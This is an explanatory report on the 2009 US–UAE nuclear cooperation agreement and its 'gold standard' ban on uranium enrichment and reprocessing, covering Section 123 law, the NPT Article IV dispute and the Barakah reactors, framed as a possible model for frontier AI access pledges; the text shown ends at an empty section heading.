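# The "gold standard" pledge to forgo uranium enrichment in United States nuclear cooperation agreements, and whether a similar pledge could work for frontier AI

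## Enrichment, reprocessing and the American law on nuclear exports

The "gold standard" is the nickname for a country's binding promise, in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel. The United Arab Emirates made the promise in 2009 and gained access to American nuclear technology. American officials then sought the same promise from other governments, mostly without success, and in July 2026 Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that leaves it a path to enrichment. Governments without leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have to decide whether to build their own advanced models or rely on foreign ones, and a supplier could in principle offer them access in exchange for a similar promise.

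### How one plant can make reactor fuel and weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going in a power reactor. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, and water absorbs some of the neutrons the reaction needs, so the fuel has to contain more uranium-235, usually 3 to 5 percent. Enrichment raises that share. Modern plants feed uranium gas through fast-spinning centrifuges. Each centrifuge pushes slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 toward its wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Repeating this through a long series of centrifuges raises the concentration to the level needed.

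Reprocessing comes late in the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel. While a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. The plutonium can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

A country can run reactors for decades without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. It can buy enriched fuel on the world market, and some reactor vendors prefer to sell fuel with the reactor. Russia's state company Rosatom likes contracts that include fuel for the reactor's whole life, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, reports in Goodman (2026), *The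 Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, that suppliers say reliable, formally guaranteed fuel supplies spare a country the cost and technical difficulty of its own enrichment plant. An essay for the Century Foundation goes further, arguing that fuel is so easy to buy that making one's own often makes little or no economic sense. But even where buying is cheaper, a government that fears a cut-off may pay extra for independence, because a supplier may not honor its guarantee.

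The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons. The Arms Control Association describes uranium below 5 percent as reactor grade and uranium at 90 percent as weapons grade, with some research reactors using fuel of up to 20 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent. A country with a civilian enrichment plant therefore has technology and skill that would help it build a weapon sooner if its government decided to. Specialists call this latent capability, and a country can have it without intending to build a weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Responsibilities of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* warns that having these plants gives a state an option it can decide to use later.

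Reactors raise the same worry because they produce plutonium, but they are large and hard to hide. Centrifuges fit into small buildings or underground halls, and the Arms Control Association cites Iran and North Korea as evidence that they are hard to find. A declared enrichment plant under inspection is less alarming than a secret one, but it trains the engineers and creates the supply chain that a secret one would need. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, writes in *Getting Iran’s right to enrich wrong* that foreign inspectors and operators stay only as long as the host government lets them. He points to Iran, which expelled Western nuclear personnel in 1979, and notes that reactors may run for 80 years.

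### Whether states have a right to enrich

Nearly every government has joined the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, quoted here from the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the first paragraph of Article IV preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", in conformity with Articles I and II. The second paragraph commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

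A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Article III requires of every party without nuclear weapons, obliges the IAEA to check that the state does not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Paul Kerr and Mary Beth Nikitin of the Congressional Research Service explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) that in practice the agency can inspect only what the state has declared. After Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s how much a state could do outside its declarations, IAEA members finalised a model in 1997 for an Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to the safeguards agreement. The protocol helps the agency look for undeclared activities by giving inspectors access to places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and by obliging the state to report more about its research and imports. By September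 2026, 160 countries had signed an Additional Protocol and 146 had one in force.

The word "enrichment" does not appear in the NPT, and governments have argued about Article IV since the treaty was written. Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) separates the question of whether the article's right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment and reprocessing or only power reactors from the question of whether a state keeps that right while violating its safeguards obligations.

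Those who read the article broadly argue from its general wording that if a state may produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and reactor fuel is a peaceful purpose, then the state has a right to make the fuel. The legal scholar Dan Joyner takes this view in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013), which extends the right to the whole fuel cycle and counts it among the fundamental rights of states in international law. At the treaty's review conference in April 2026, Iran's ambassador claimed "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and called the American demand that Iran give it up unlawful (Najafi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*). Senior officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly conceded that Iran had such a right, according to the Nonproliferation Policy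 Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, which regards the concession as a plain mistake.

Sokolski, who directs that centre, gives the narrow reading. In 1967 several developing countries proposed amendments that would have guaranteed access to the entire fuel cycle, and the negotiators rejected them. According to Sokolski, the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates explained that this was because making nuclear fuel brings a state so close to a bomb that inspectors could not detect a diversion in time to stop it. He concludes that no one can safeguard fuel-making properly, and that it should not count as "peaceful".

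The negotiating record does not fully support either side. Goodman agrees that the drafters rejected amendments on fuel-cycle technology and deliberately left the article vague. But he also reports that American negotiators told other governments during the talks that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under IAEA safeguards, and that the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. These statements are strong evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together. Later practice is also strong evidence. Sokolski himself lists Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany as states without nuclear weapons that Washington allowed to make fuel, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that making fuel was never a peaceful activity under the treaty.

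Goodman's own position seems the best supported. The treaty generally permits a state to enrich if it does so openly, under safeguards and without a weapons purpose. It does not entitle any state to another's technology. The United States made clear in the negotiations that the "fullest possible exchange" would not override export controls or compel a supplier to sell. Goodman also holds that a state which diverts material or works in secret loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful. American diplomats have lately preferred this argument. Sokolski reports that Christopher Yeaw, the American representative at the 2026 conference, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary", but his prepared text, Yeaw (2026), *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, relies on Iran's violation of Article III and makes no argument about Article IV. States are not close to agreeing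 on an interpretation. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) records that the conference closed in May without a final document, the third in a row to do so.

Both sides can therefore bargain over a pledge like the gold standard, because the supplier may lawfully refuse to sell and the customer may lawfully enrich and can ask for something in return for giving that up. The Century Foundation essay argues that once others concede that states have a right to make fuel, no guarantee or subsidy is likely to persuade those states to give it up.

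### What Section 123 requires

Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States cannot export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel until it has an agreement with the receiving country, known as a 123 agreement. It has more than 20 of these with individual countries, and others with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Even with an agreement in place, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license the exports.

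The statute, which stands in *The Public Health and Welfare*, Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lists nine conditions. They fall into five groups:

- On inspection, the partner guarantees safeguards on everything it receives, and on the nuclear material it makes with it, for as long as these remain under its control, even if the agreement ends. A partner without nuclear weapons must also keep IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied them.
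- On use, the partner promises that nothing it receives will serve a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose. If it detonates a nuclear device, or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the material and equipment back.
- On security, the partner must protect the material physically.
- On consent, the partner needs American approval before it passes material, facilities or classified data to anyone else, before it enriches or reprocesses material that the agreement covers, and before it chooses where to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
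- On copies, if the partner uses sensitive American technology to build another plant or make more material, all these conditions apply to the result.

The Atomic Energy Act requires consent rights over enrichment and reprocessing, but it does not require partners to forgo either activity. Kerr and Nikitin note this limit and report that some experts want Washington to insist that partners forgo both. The consent rights also cover only activities that involve American material or equipment. Suppose a country buys an American reactor and mines its own uranium. It needs Washington's approval to reprocess any fuel that has been in that reactor, wherever the uranium came from. But it can enrich its own uranium without American approval, in a plant that it designed itself or bought from someone else. A country that has taken the gold standard pledge can neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel.

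The United States can also give its consent generously. In August 1978 the Department of Energy submitted to Congress a Japanese request to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The two governments handled such shipments through separate approvals for ten years, until a revised agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent, a single approval for a whole programme. It covered transfers of spent fuel to Europe for 30 years. The revision was controversial, but Congress let it through. India's agreement grants consent to reprocess provided that India first builds a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. When the United States consents to reprocessing after an agreement is in force, the Secretary of Energy must find that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security", report the reasons to Congress and normally wait 15 days of session. For a plant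 that had not reprocessed power-reactor fuel before March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must also judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other state could turn the material into a bomb.

### How Congress reviews an agreement

The State Department negotiates a 123 agreement with technical help from the Department of Energy, whose secretary must concur. The State Department then writes an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with a classified annex, in which it assesses whether the agreement meets the nine conditions and whether the safeguards are adequate. The President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defense and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to them.

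The nine conditions do not require a partner to have an Additional Protocol, but a 2019 law makes an agreement without one slower and more conspicuous. If the partner is not implementing an Additional Protocol, the President may not send Congress the assessment, and the main review period cannot begin without it. The President can lift this bar by submitting a report on why the agreement serves American security and then waiting 90 days. Partners that already had an agreement in effect in June 2019 are exempt.

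Congress then has 90 days of "continuous session" to review the agreement. The President consults the foreign affairs committees of both chambers for the first 30 days, and the agreement is before the full Congress for the other 60. Every day counts, including weekends, except those when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its final session, the count restarts from zero. The committees must hold hearings and report. If either has not reported after 45 days, the resolution on the agreement automatically leaves that committee and moves toward a vote under expedited rules.

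If an agreement meets all nine conditions, it can enter into force at the end of the review period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. The President can veto that resolution, and probably will, having submitted the agreement. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so an agreement can take effect even when majorities in the House and the Senate oppose it. The Saudi agreement, which President Trump sent to Congress in August 2026, is under review on these terms.

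The President may also exempt an agreement from one or more of the conditions after finding that insisting on them would seriously prejudice American nonproliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defense and security. Unlike other agreements, an exempted one cannot take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. India has never joined the NPT and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so Congress passed one act in 2006 to permit an exemption for its agreement and another in 2008 to approve the agreement.

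Congress had more power to block agreements before 1985, when it could stop one by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on whether such legislative vetoes were constitutional, and two years later Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint one. Members who dislike an agreement can still let it pass with conditions. In 1985 they barred export licences under the agreement with China until the President had certified that China would use the items only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown they suspended the cooperation and demanded a further certification. President Clinton supplied the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March, some 12 years after Congress had approved it.

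### Why Washington wanted more than consent

Much of this law was written after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India described the device as peaceful, but its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. The main exporting countries reacted by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first export guidelines in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of cooperation for states without nuclear weapons, gave Congress a say over export licences, and provided for a halt to exports if a partner tested a device or violated its safeguards.

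These rules addressed the Indian case, in which a customer misused what it had bought, but they did less about a country that developed enrichment outside any American agreement. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities. In February 2004 President Bush proposed confining enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that already had it. Suppliers would refuse to provide enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state without a full-scale working plant, and states that renounced both activities would get reliable access to reactor fuel. The proposal offered every state the same exchange of renunciation for supply that the Emirati agreement contained five years later.

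The proposal was poorly received, and Goodman writes that some governments suspected an attempt to take away their right to the fuel cycle. In May 2005 an American official replied, in remarks that appear in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, that efforts to restrict the spread of enrichment and reprocessing were in no way inconsistent with the treaty. That was a reasonable answer on the law, since Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell the technology. It did not address the complaint about fairness, because the proposal would have permanently divided countries into those that make fuel and those that buy it.

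The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, never adopted Bush's ban. In 2011 it agreed on criteria that any state could in principle meet. Under the revised guidelines, a supplier should authorise exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology only if the recipient has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until the protocol is in force, the recipient can use other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's board, including a regional system of accounting and control. That alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear material and have not signed an Additional Protocol.

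The guidelines do not legally bind the group's members, and they cover only what one country sells to another. A state that builds centrifuges to its own design does not need a supplier's permission, nor does it need American consent if it keeps American material out of them. Washington needed a promise from the state itself not to enrich uranium to close that gap, and by 2011 the United Arab Emirates had made one.

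## What the United Arab Emirates promised in 2009

The Emirates announced their pledge not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel about 20 months before it became binding. On 20 April 2008 the government published a policy paper on nuclear energy. Officials had worked on it for six months and consulted the IAEA and eight governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008). The cabinet had endorsed it in March. At the launch the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, said the government was renouncing "any domestic enrichment or reprocessing capabilities" to limit the danger of proliferation, and would rely on long-term supplies of foreign fuel (Energy Daily).

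The State Department later quoted the paper's main commitments in its proliferation assessment, which Congress received with the final agreement and the President's message. All three documents are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). The paper ruled out enrichment and reprocessing, both while the UAE government was evaluating nuclear power and in any later programme. It also ruled out every other fuel-cycle activity except managing and disposing of waste. The government wanted contracts with reliable suppliers to provide fuel and, if possible, remove the spent fuel. It hoped to establish "a new model" by which other states without nuclear industries could build reactors with international support.

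On 21 April 2008 the United States and the Emirates signed a memorandum of understanding that repeated the commitment. *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (Blanchard and Kerr, 2009) notes that the memorandum was a statement of intent with no legal force. A later Emirati government could have reversed the policy without breaking a binding promise.

### How the policy became a binding article

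Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Sheikh Abdullah signed a first version of the 123 agreement on 15 January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration. This version did not forbid enrichment, but according to Blanchard and Kerr, it gave the United States the right to end cooperation and take back what it had supplied if the Emirates acquired "sensitive nuclear facilities" or began activities related to enrichment or reprocessing.

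Howard Berman, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the draft did not do enough to stop the Emirates from enriching uranium. Other members of Congress distrusted the country because of its record on exports. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through Dubai, and American prosecutors and Treasury officials had recently named companies in the Emirates that helped Iran buy military goods. The Emirates had adopted a stronger export control law in 2007, but Blanchard and Kerr found in May 2009 that the government had not yet issued the regulations to implement it. A House bill would have delayed the agreement until the President certified that the Emirates had acted against illicit trade with Iran.

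The review procedure gave these members another reason to want a binding article. Congress reviews a 123 agreement once, before it takes effect. If the Emirates had later dropped their policy, Congress would have had no vote on the change. Changing an article requires amending the agreement, and the amended agreement needs a new proliferation assessment and goes back to Congress.

The Obama administration reopened the text. In an April 2009 memorandum, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Secretary of Energy Steven Chu told the President that the two governments had done so "principally to add a provision explicitly prohibiting" the Emirates from possessing such facilities and from enriching or reprocessing on their territory. The provision became Article 7, which congressional staff described to Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, as the most notable change.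 The January text had also let the Emirates send spent fuel to Europe only while they kept to their declared policy. The final text omits that condition, presumably because Article 7 had made it unnecessary.

James Steinberg, the Deputy Secretary of State, signed the revised agreement on 21 May 2009. President Obama sent it to Congress the same day and told members that no American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. *Senate Hearing 111-331*, the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on the agreement, describes the renunciation as "not merely a pledge" and says that Article 7 explicitly prohibits the renounced activities. The review period ended on 17 October, the Emirati cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed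 U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, a later edition of Blanchard and Kerr's report.

The revision changed the American remedies very little. Both versions let Washington stop cooperating and demand its goods back. But the United States gained a legal obligation on the Emirates, which they cannot cancel alone and which can outlast the agreement.

### What Article 7 forbids

Article 7 is one sentence long and contains three prohibitions:

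- The Emirates "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities" within their territory. The agreement defines these as plants designed or used primarily to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel, produce heavy water or make fuel that contains plutonium. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a reactor that uses it can run on unenriched uranium.
- They may not engage in other activities within their territory "for, or relating to," enrichment or reprocessing. This covers work on a small scale, in a laboratory or workshop that nobody would call a plant.
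- They may not alter plutonium, uranium-233, highly enriched uranium or irradiated nuclear material on their territory, except by irradiating it in a reactor. Without this rule a state could argue that cutting up or dissolving spent fuel was not yet reprocessing. If Washington agrees, the Emirates may examine used fuel to see how it performed.

The prohibition is therefore wider than the nickname "gold standard" suggests, since it includes heavy water and plutonium fuel. But it does not cover the whole fuel cycle. The Emirates may explore for uranium and mine it, and the agreement lists uranium exploration as a field of cooperation. They may also make fuel rods from imported low-enriched uranium, although the 2008 policy paper, which was not binding, had ruled out making fuel rods.

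Article 7 applies wherever the equipment and uranium come from, while the ordinary consent rights in Article 6 cover only material linked to American supplies. The Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the agreement, adds that any enrichment or reprocessing the two governments approve under Article 6 will take place outside the Emirates.

Suppose the Emirates bought natural uranium from Kazakhstan and enriched it near Abu Dhabi in centrifuges of Pakistani design. The NPT would allow this if the plant were peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Article 6 would not apply, because neither the uranium nor the centrifuges came from the United States and the uranium had never been in an American reactor. Article 10 would require the Emirates to accept IAEA inspections at the plant, but inspectors cannot close a plant for enriching uranium. Only Article 7 and the Emirates' own nuclear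 law would make the enrichment illegal.

| Activity | Ordinary consent rights (Article 6) | Renunciation (Article 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching American uranium in the Emirates | Require American consent | Forbids it |
| Enriching other uranium in the Emirates, in a plant without American technology | Do not apply | Forbids it |
| Reprocessing fuel in the Emirates that has no connection with American supplies | Do not apply | Forbids it |
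| Making ordinary fuel rods in the Emirates from low-enriched uranium | Do not apply | Allows it |
| Owning a share of an enrichment plant abroad | Apply only to American uranium | Does not apply |

Critics told Arms Control Today that the restriction does not apply to other suppliers, such as France. France is not a party to the agreement, so a French company could offer the Emirates an enrichment plant without violating it, but the Emirates would violate it by accepting. The criticism is stronger on enforcement, because the United States can punish a breach by withholding American goods, and that threat is weaker if the Emirates can get reactors and fuel elsewhere.

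### What Washington may do after a breach

If the Emirates materially violate Article 7, Article 13 allows the United States to stop all further cooperation, to terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice, and to require the return of the material, equipment and components it has transferred, along with any plutonium or other fissionable material produced with them.

The right of return has limits. In the example of the Pakistani centrifuges, Washington could take back its own fuel and reactor parts but not the centrifuges or the Kazakh uranium, which would worry it most. It would also have to pay fair market value for whatever it removed, and removing parts from a working reactor would be far harder than shipping out unused fuel.

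Before it acts, the United States must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was not, and the Emirates can correct it, the United States must try to give them a reasonable period to do so. The two governments are to settle disputes by negotiation and other peaceful means, possibly with an inquiry by experts from a body such as the IAEA. The agreement does not provide for a court or an arbitrator, so in practice the United States would judge for itself whether a violation was serious enough to justify ending the agreement.

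Washington can also act when the Emirates have not breached the agreement. Under the Agreed Minute, it may require them to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to the United States or a third country if it sees "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint". This power comes from the 1981 American agreement with Egypt. Washington could use it if war or revolution threatened a store of spent fuel, but it does not cover material from other suppliers.

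### How long the promise lasts

The Arms Control Association describes the gold standard as a requirement to forgo enrichment and reprocessing permanently. The Emirati agreement falls slightly short of that because its 30-year term ends in December 2039, though the two governments may extend it. No clause lets either side withdraw at will before then.

The ban in Article 7 can continue after the agreement ends. Under Article 17, it stays in effect as long as any items covered by the agreement's main controls remain in the Emirates or under Emirati control elsewhere, unless the two governments agree that the items are no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. These items include spent fuel that came from American uranium or from a reactor the United States supplied. Running such a reactor for decades leaves a lot of spent fuel, so the ban could easily last beyond 2039.

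Read literally, Article 17 could release the Emirates from their promise after they broke it. If they built an enrichment plant, and the United States responded by terminating the agreement and removing everything it had supplied, nothing would remain in the country to keep Article 7 in effect. The United States therefore has a reason not to use all its remedies at once.

The two governments can also agree to end or loosen the ban. Either may ask for a review at any time, for example because of events in the region or changes in the Emirates' energy needs, but both must approve any amendment. A separate clause lets the Emirates ask for changes if another Middle Eastern state gets better terms. No third country has a say, because the Emirates made the promise only to the United States.

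The Emirates also did not concede that they have no right to enrich. Article 12 provides that nothing in the agreement affects the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, in words that follow Article IV of the NPT, and Article 4 refers to the renunciation as a "voluntary decision". The simplest way to reconcile this with the ban in Article 7 is that the Emirates kept whatever right the NPT gives them and agreed with one supplier not to use it at home. They could therefore accept the ban without taking a side in the dispute over Article IV, and so could other governments later.

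### What the Emirates may still do

The agreement does not make clear how much research the Emirates may do. Building a test centrifuge in Abu Dhabi would almost certainly count as an activity "relating to" enrichment, but a study of the world fuel market would not, because Article 3 expressly allows the two countries to exchange studies of the fuel cycle. A university course on isotope separation is harder to classify, because the agreement has no definition that would determine whether it counts.

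Emirati engineers may study or work at a foreign enrichment plant, and an Emirati fund may own part of one, because Article 7 twice limits the pledge to activities within Emirati territory. Article 10, on safeguards, also covers activities that the Emirates control anywhere in the world, and the negotiators could have used that wider wording in Article 7. The United States cannot transfer sensitive nuclear technology under the agreement, so another country would have to admit the engineers or investors. Allowing training abroad leaves a gap in the pledge, because skilled people are part of latent capability. The Emirates would still have to build a plant to enrich uranium at home, and Article 7 forbids that.

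The Emirates can also send their spent fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing. The United States gave advance consent for this in the Agreed Minute, on three conditions. The Emirates must keep records and notify Washington of each shipment. They must confirm in writing beforehand that the material will be held within Euratom under its agreement with the United States. And they need further American agreement before any recovered plutonium or uranium comes back. Either government may cancel the arrangement if a condition is not met or if it sees exceptional security concerns.

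The Emirates had asked for this consent because a country that gives up reprocessing has fewer ways to deal with its spent fuel. The State Department accepted this argument in its assessment and added that moving spent fuel out of the Middle East was good for nonproliferation in itself. It modelled the terms on Norway's 1984 agreement. They are stricter than those for Japan and Switzerland, which, according to Blanchard and Kerr, have advance consent to take back recovered plutonium for their civil nuclear programmes. The Emirates can therefore manage its waste through reprocessing without keeping separated plutonium at home.

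### The ban in Emirati law

In 2009 the Emirates also wrote the pledge into their own law. Article 2 of *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* prohibits anyone from designing, constructing, developing or operating enrichment or reprocessing ("Re-Treatment" in the official English translation) facilities inside the country. The law defines enrichment as any process that raises the uranium-235 content above 0.72 percent, roughly the natural level, so it makes no exception for reactor fuel. President Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed it on 4 October, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law*. The government had taken advice on the draft from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and France.

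The law goes further than Article 7 by covering private companies as well as the state. Article 7 binds the Emirati government, and it is debatable whether it covers a private workshop that the government knew nothing about. The law clearly covers such a workshop, and it expressly applies in the free zones, where foreign companies operate under special rules. This mattered in practice because Khan had used Dubai.

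The law also has no expiry date, so it would still forbid enrichment even if the agreement ended and everything American left the country. But the law is easier to change than the agreement. The President issued it on the energy minister's proposal and with the cabinet's approval, and the Emirates can repeal it without consulting the United States. If they did so while Article 7 was in effect, enrichment would become legal under Emirati law but would still violate the agreement.

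### Where the phrase "gold standard" comes from

It is unclear who first called the Emirati arrangement a gold standard. The official documents of 2009 use the more modest word "model". Obama wrote that the agreement could "serve as a model for other countries in the region", and Clinton and Chu used almost the same words. Emirati officials also used the term. Hamad Al Kaabi, the country's representative to the IAEA, said in the UAE Embassy's *President Obama Advances US UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* that the Emirates were "establishing a model" for using nuclear energy without adding to the risk of proliferation.

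By 2013 the stronger phrase was in common use. A profile of the country's nuclear programme published by the IAEA (2013) credits it to "government officials, nonproliferation advocates, and energy experts worldwide", without naming any of them. In the profile, the phrase describes the Emirates' whole approach to nuclear energy, including its standards of safety and openness. In American debates it came to mean the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol as well.

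The 2009 agreement also meets the congressional definition. The Agreed Minute required the Emirates to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any nuclear exports to them, a condition no earlier American agreement had contained. The Emirates also had to give up their Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed inspection rules for states with very little nuclear material.

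## What the Emirates received, and what the pledge cost them

On 27 December 2009, ten days after the 123 agreement entered into force, a South Korean consortium signed a contract to build four power reactors in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates still needed Washington's agreement, because the Korean reactor contained American parts and derived from an American design.

### American parts in a South Korean reactor

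The state-owned Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) led the consortium. Its reactor, the APR1400, is a modified version of a design by the American company Combustion Engineering, which later became part of Westinghouse. American export controls therefore applied to the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market*. Westinghouse had to obtain authorisation from the Department of Energy in March 2010 before sharing information about the technology with the Emirates.

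*ROK-U.S. Civil Nuclear and Nonproliferation Collaboration in Third Countries* (McGoldrick, Einhorn and colleagues, 2015) lists the reactor parts that require a 123 agreement with the buyer: pressure vessels, primary coolant pumps, complete control rod drives and the machines that load fuel into some reactors. The rule also applies when another country re-exports the American item. Westinghouse's share of the Barakah project included the reactor coolant pumps, according to World Nuclear News' *US bank finances UAE project*, so South Korea could not have delivered the plant as designed without an agreement between the United States and the Emirates. Technical information can go to a country without a 123 agreement, but in 2015 the Secretary of Energy had to specifically authorise transfers to certain listed countries, including the Emirates, and considered, among other factors, whether the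 country had an agreement.

The agreement permitted American nuclear exports to the Emirates but did not require any. It did not bring American finance either. In September 2012 the US Export-Import Bank authorised a $2 billion loan for American equipment and services at Barakah, but according to a note on the bank's *Ex-Im Approves $2 Billion in Financing for Nuclear Power Plant in U.A.E* (2012), it later cancelled the loan without paying out any money.

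The permission was still valuable because it let the Emirates take the cheapest offer. Areva of France and an alliance of General Electric and Hitachi had also bid. The Congressional Research Service cites two press reports comparing KEPCO's $20 billion bid with Areva's. One said KEPCO's was 30 percent lower, which implies a gap of about $9 billion, and the other said the gap was $16 billion. A French reactor would have depended much less on American consent, so the Emirates could probably have bought one without a 123 agreement for $9 billion to $16 billion more. This is a rough estimate, since the bids may not have covered the same work. It is also an estimate of what the whole agreement was worth, and the agreement could legally have gone ahead without the ban on enrichment.

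### The four reactors at Barakah

The contract covered construction, commissioning and the first fuel for four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* puts its value at about $20.4 billion, much of it at a fixed price. In 2016 KEPCO took an 18 percent stake in the project company. The company managed $24.4 billion of finance, which covered the construction contract, interest, the first fuel and an allowance for inflation. Abu Dhabi's finance department agreed to lend up to $16.2 billion of this. The final cost is less certain, but MEED's *Westinghouse and Korean firms resolve nuclear dispute* puts it at $43 billion for the four units, about twice the original contract value.

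The Emirates expected the reactors to start between 2017 and 2020. Unit 1 began commercial operation in April 2021, unit 2 in March 2022, unit 3 in February 2023 and unit 4 in September 2024. Part of the delay came from the country's own regulator, which made more than 400 adverse findings in 2018 about the operator's readiness to run the plant. Some arose because Korean and Arabic speakers had to work together in English.

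Barakah produced 40 terawatt-hours in its first year with all four units running. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says the plant supplies 25 percent of the country's electricity needs, while the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates* gives a range of 20 to 25 percent. Barakah also frees natural gas for export, because gas-fired power stations had supplied most of the country's electricity.

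The Emirates hired much of the expertise from abroad. William Travers, a former executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the first head of the Emirati regulator, and the Colorado firm CH2M Hill helped manage the programme. Hiring abroad was faster than training a national workforce first, and it let American companies and officials see the programme closely.

### Why Abu Dhabi accepted

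The government mainly wanted electricity. Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026) reports that a 2007 study for Abu Dhabi projected the country would need about 40,000 megawatts of generating capacity by 2020, roughly twice what it then expected to have. According to Blanchard and Kerr's summary, the 2008 policy paper found problems with every alternative to nuclear power. Domestic gas would fall short, and burning oil at home would mean losing export revenue. Coal was cheaper but dirty, and would have to be imported. Solar and wind could supply only 6 to 7 percent of peak demand by 2020. An enrichment plant would have added no generating capacity, and a dispute with Washington over one could have delayed the reactors.

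The Emirates also depended on the United States for their defence. They let American forces use Al Dhafra air base, and in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of more than $19.4 billion in possible arms sales to them. The pledge helped protect this relationship from the country's critics in Congress. Stein (2009) judged in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* that Congress was unlikely to reject the agreement, even though these critics also objected to the country's human rights record.

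The pledge also set the Emirati programme apart from Iran's. In August 2007 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that a reactor alone "means nothing", but that a country with an industrial enrichment plant could make a bomb within a few months. The Emirates planned to have reactors without such a plant. Iran was enriching uranium but did not connect its first power reactor, at Bushehr, to the grid until 2011. Russia's Rosatom still supplies Bushehr's fuel and takes it back after use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Barakah nuclear plant and regional atomic programmes* (2026). American officials were helping one Gulf state build reactors while opposing enrichment in another, which gave them a practical answer to the charge that they wanted to deny the region nuclear power.

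### How the Emirates secure their fuel

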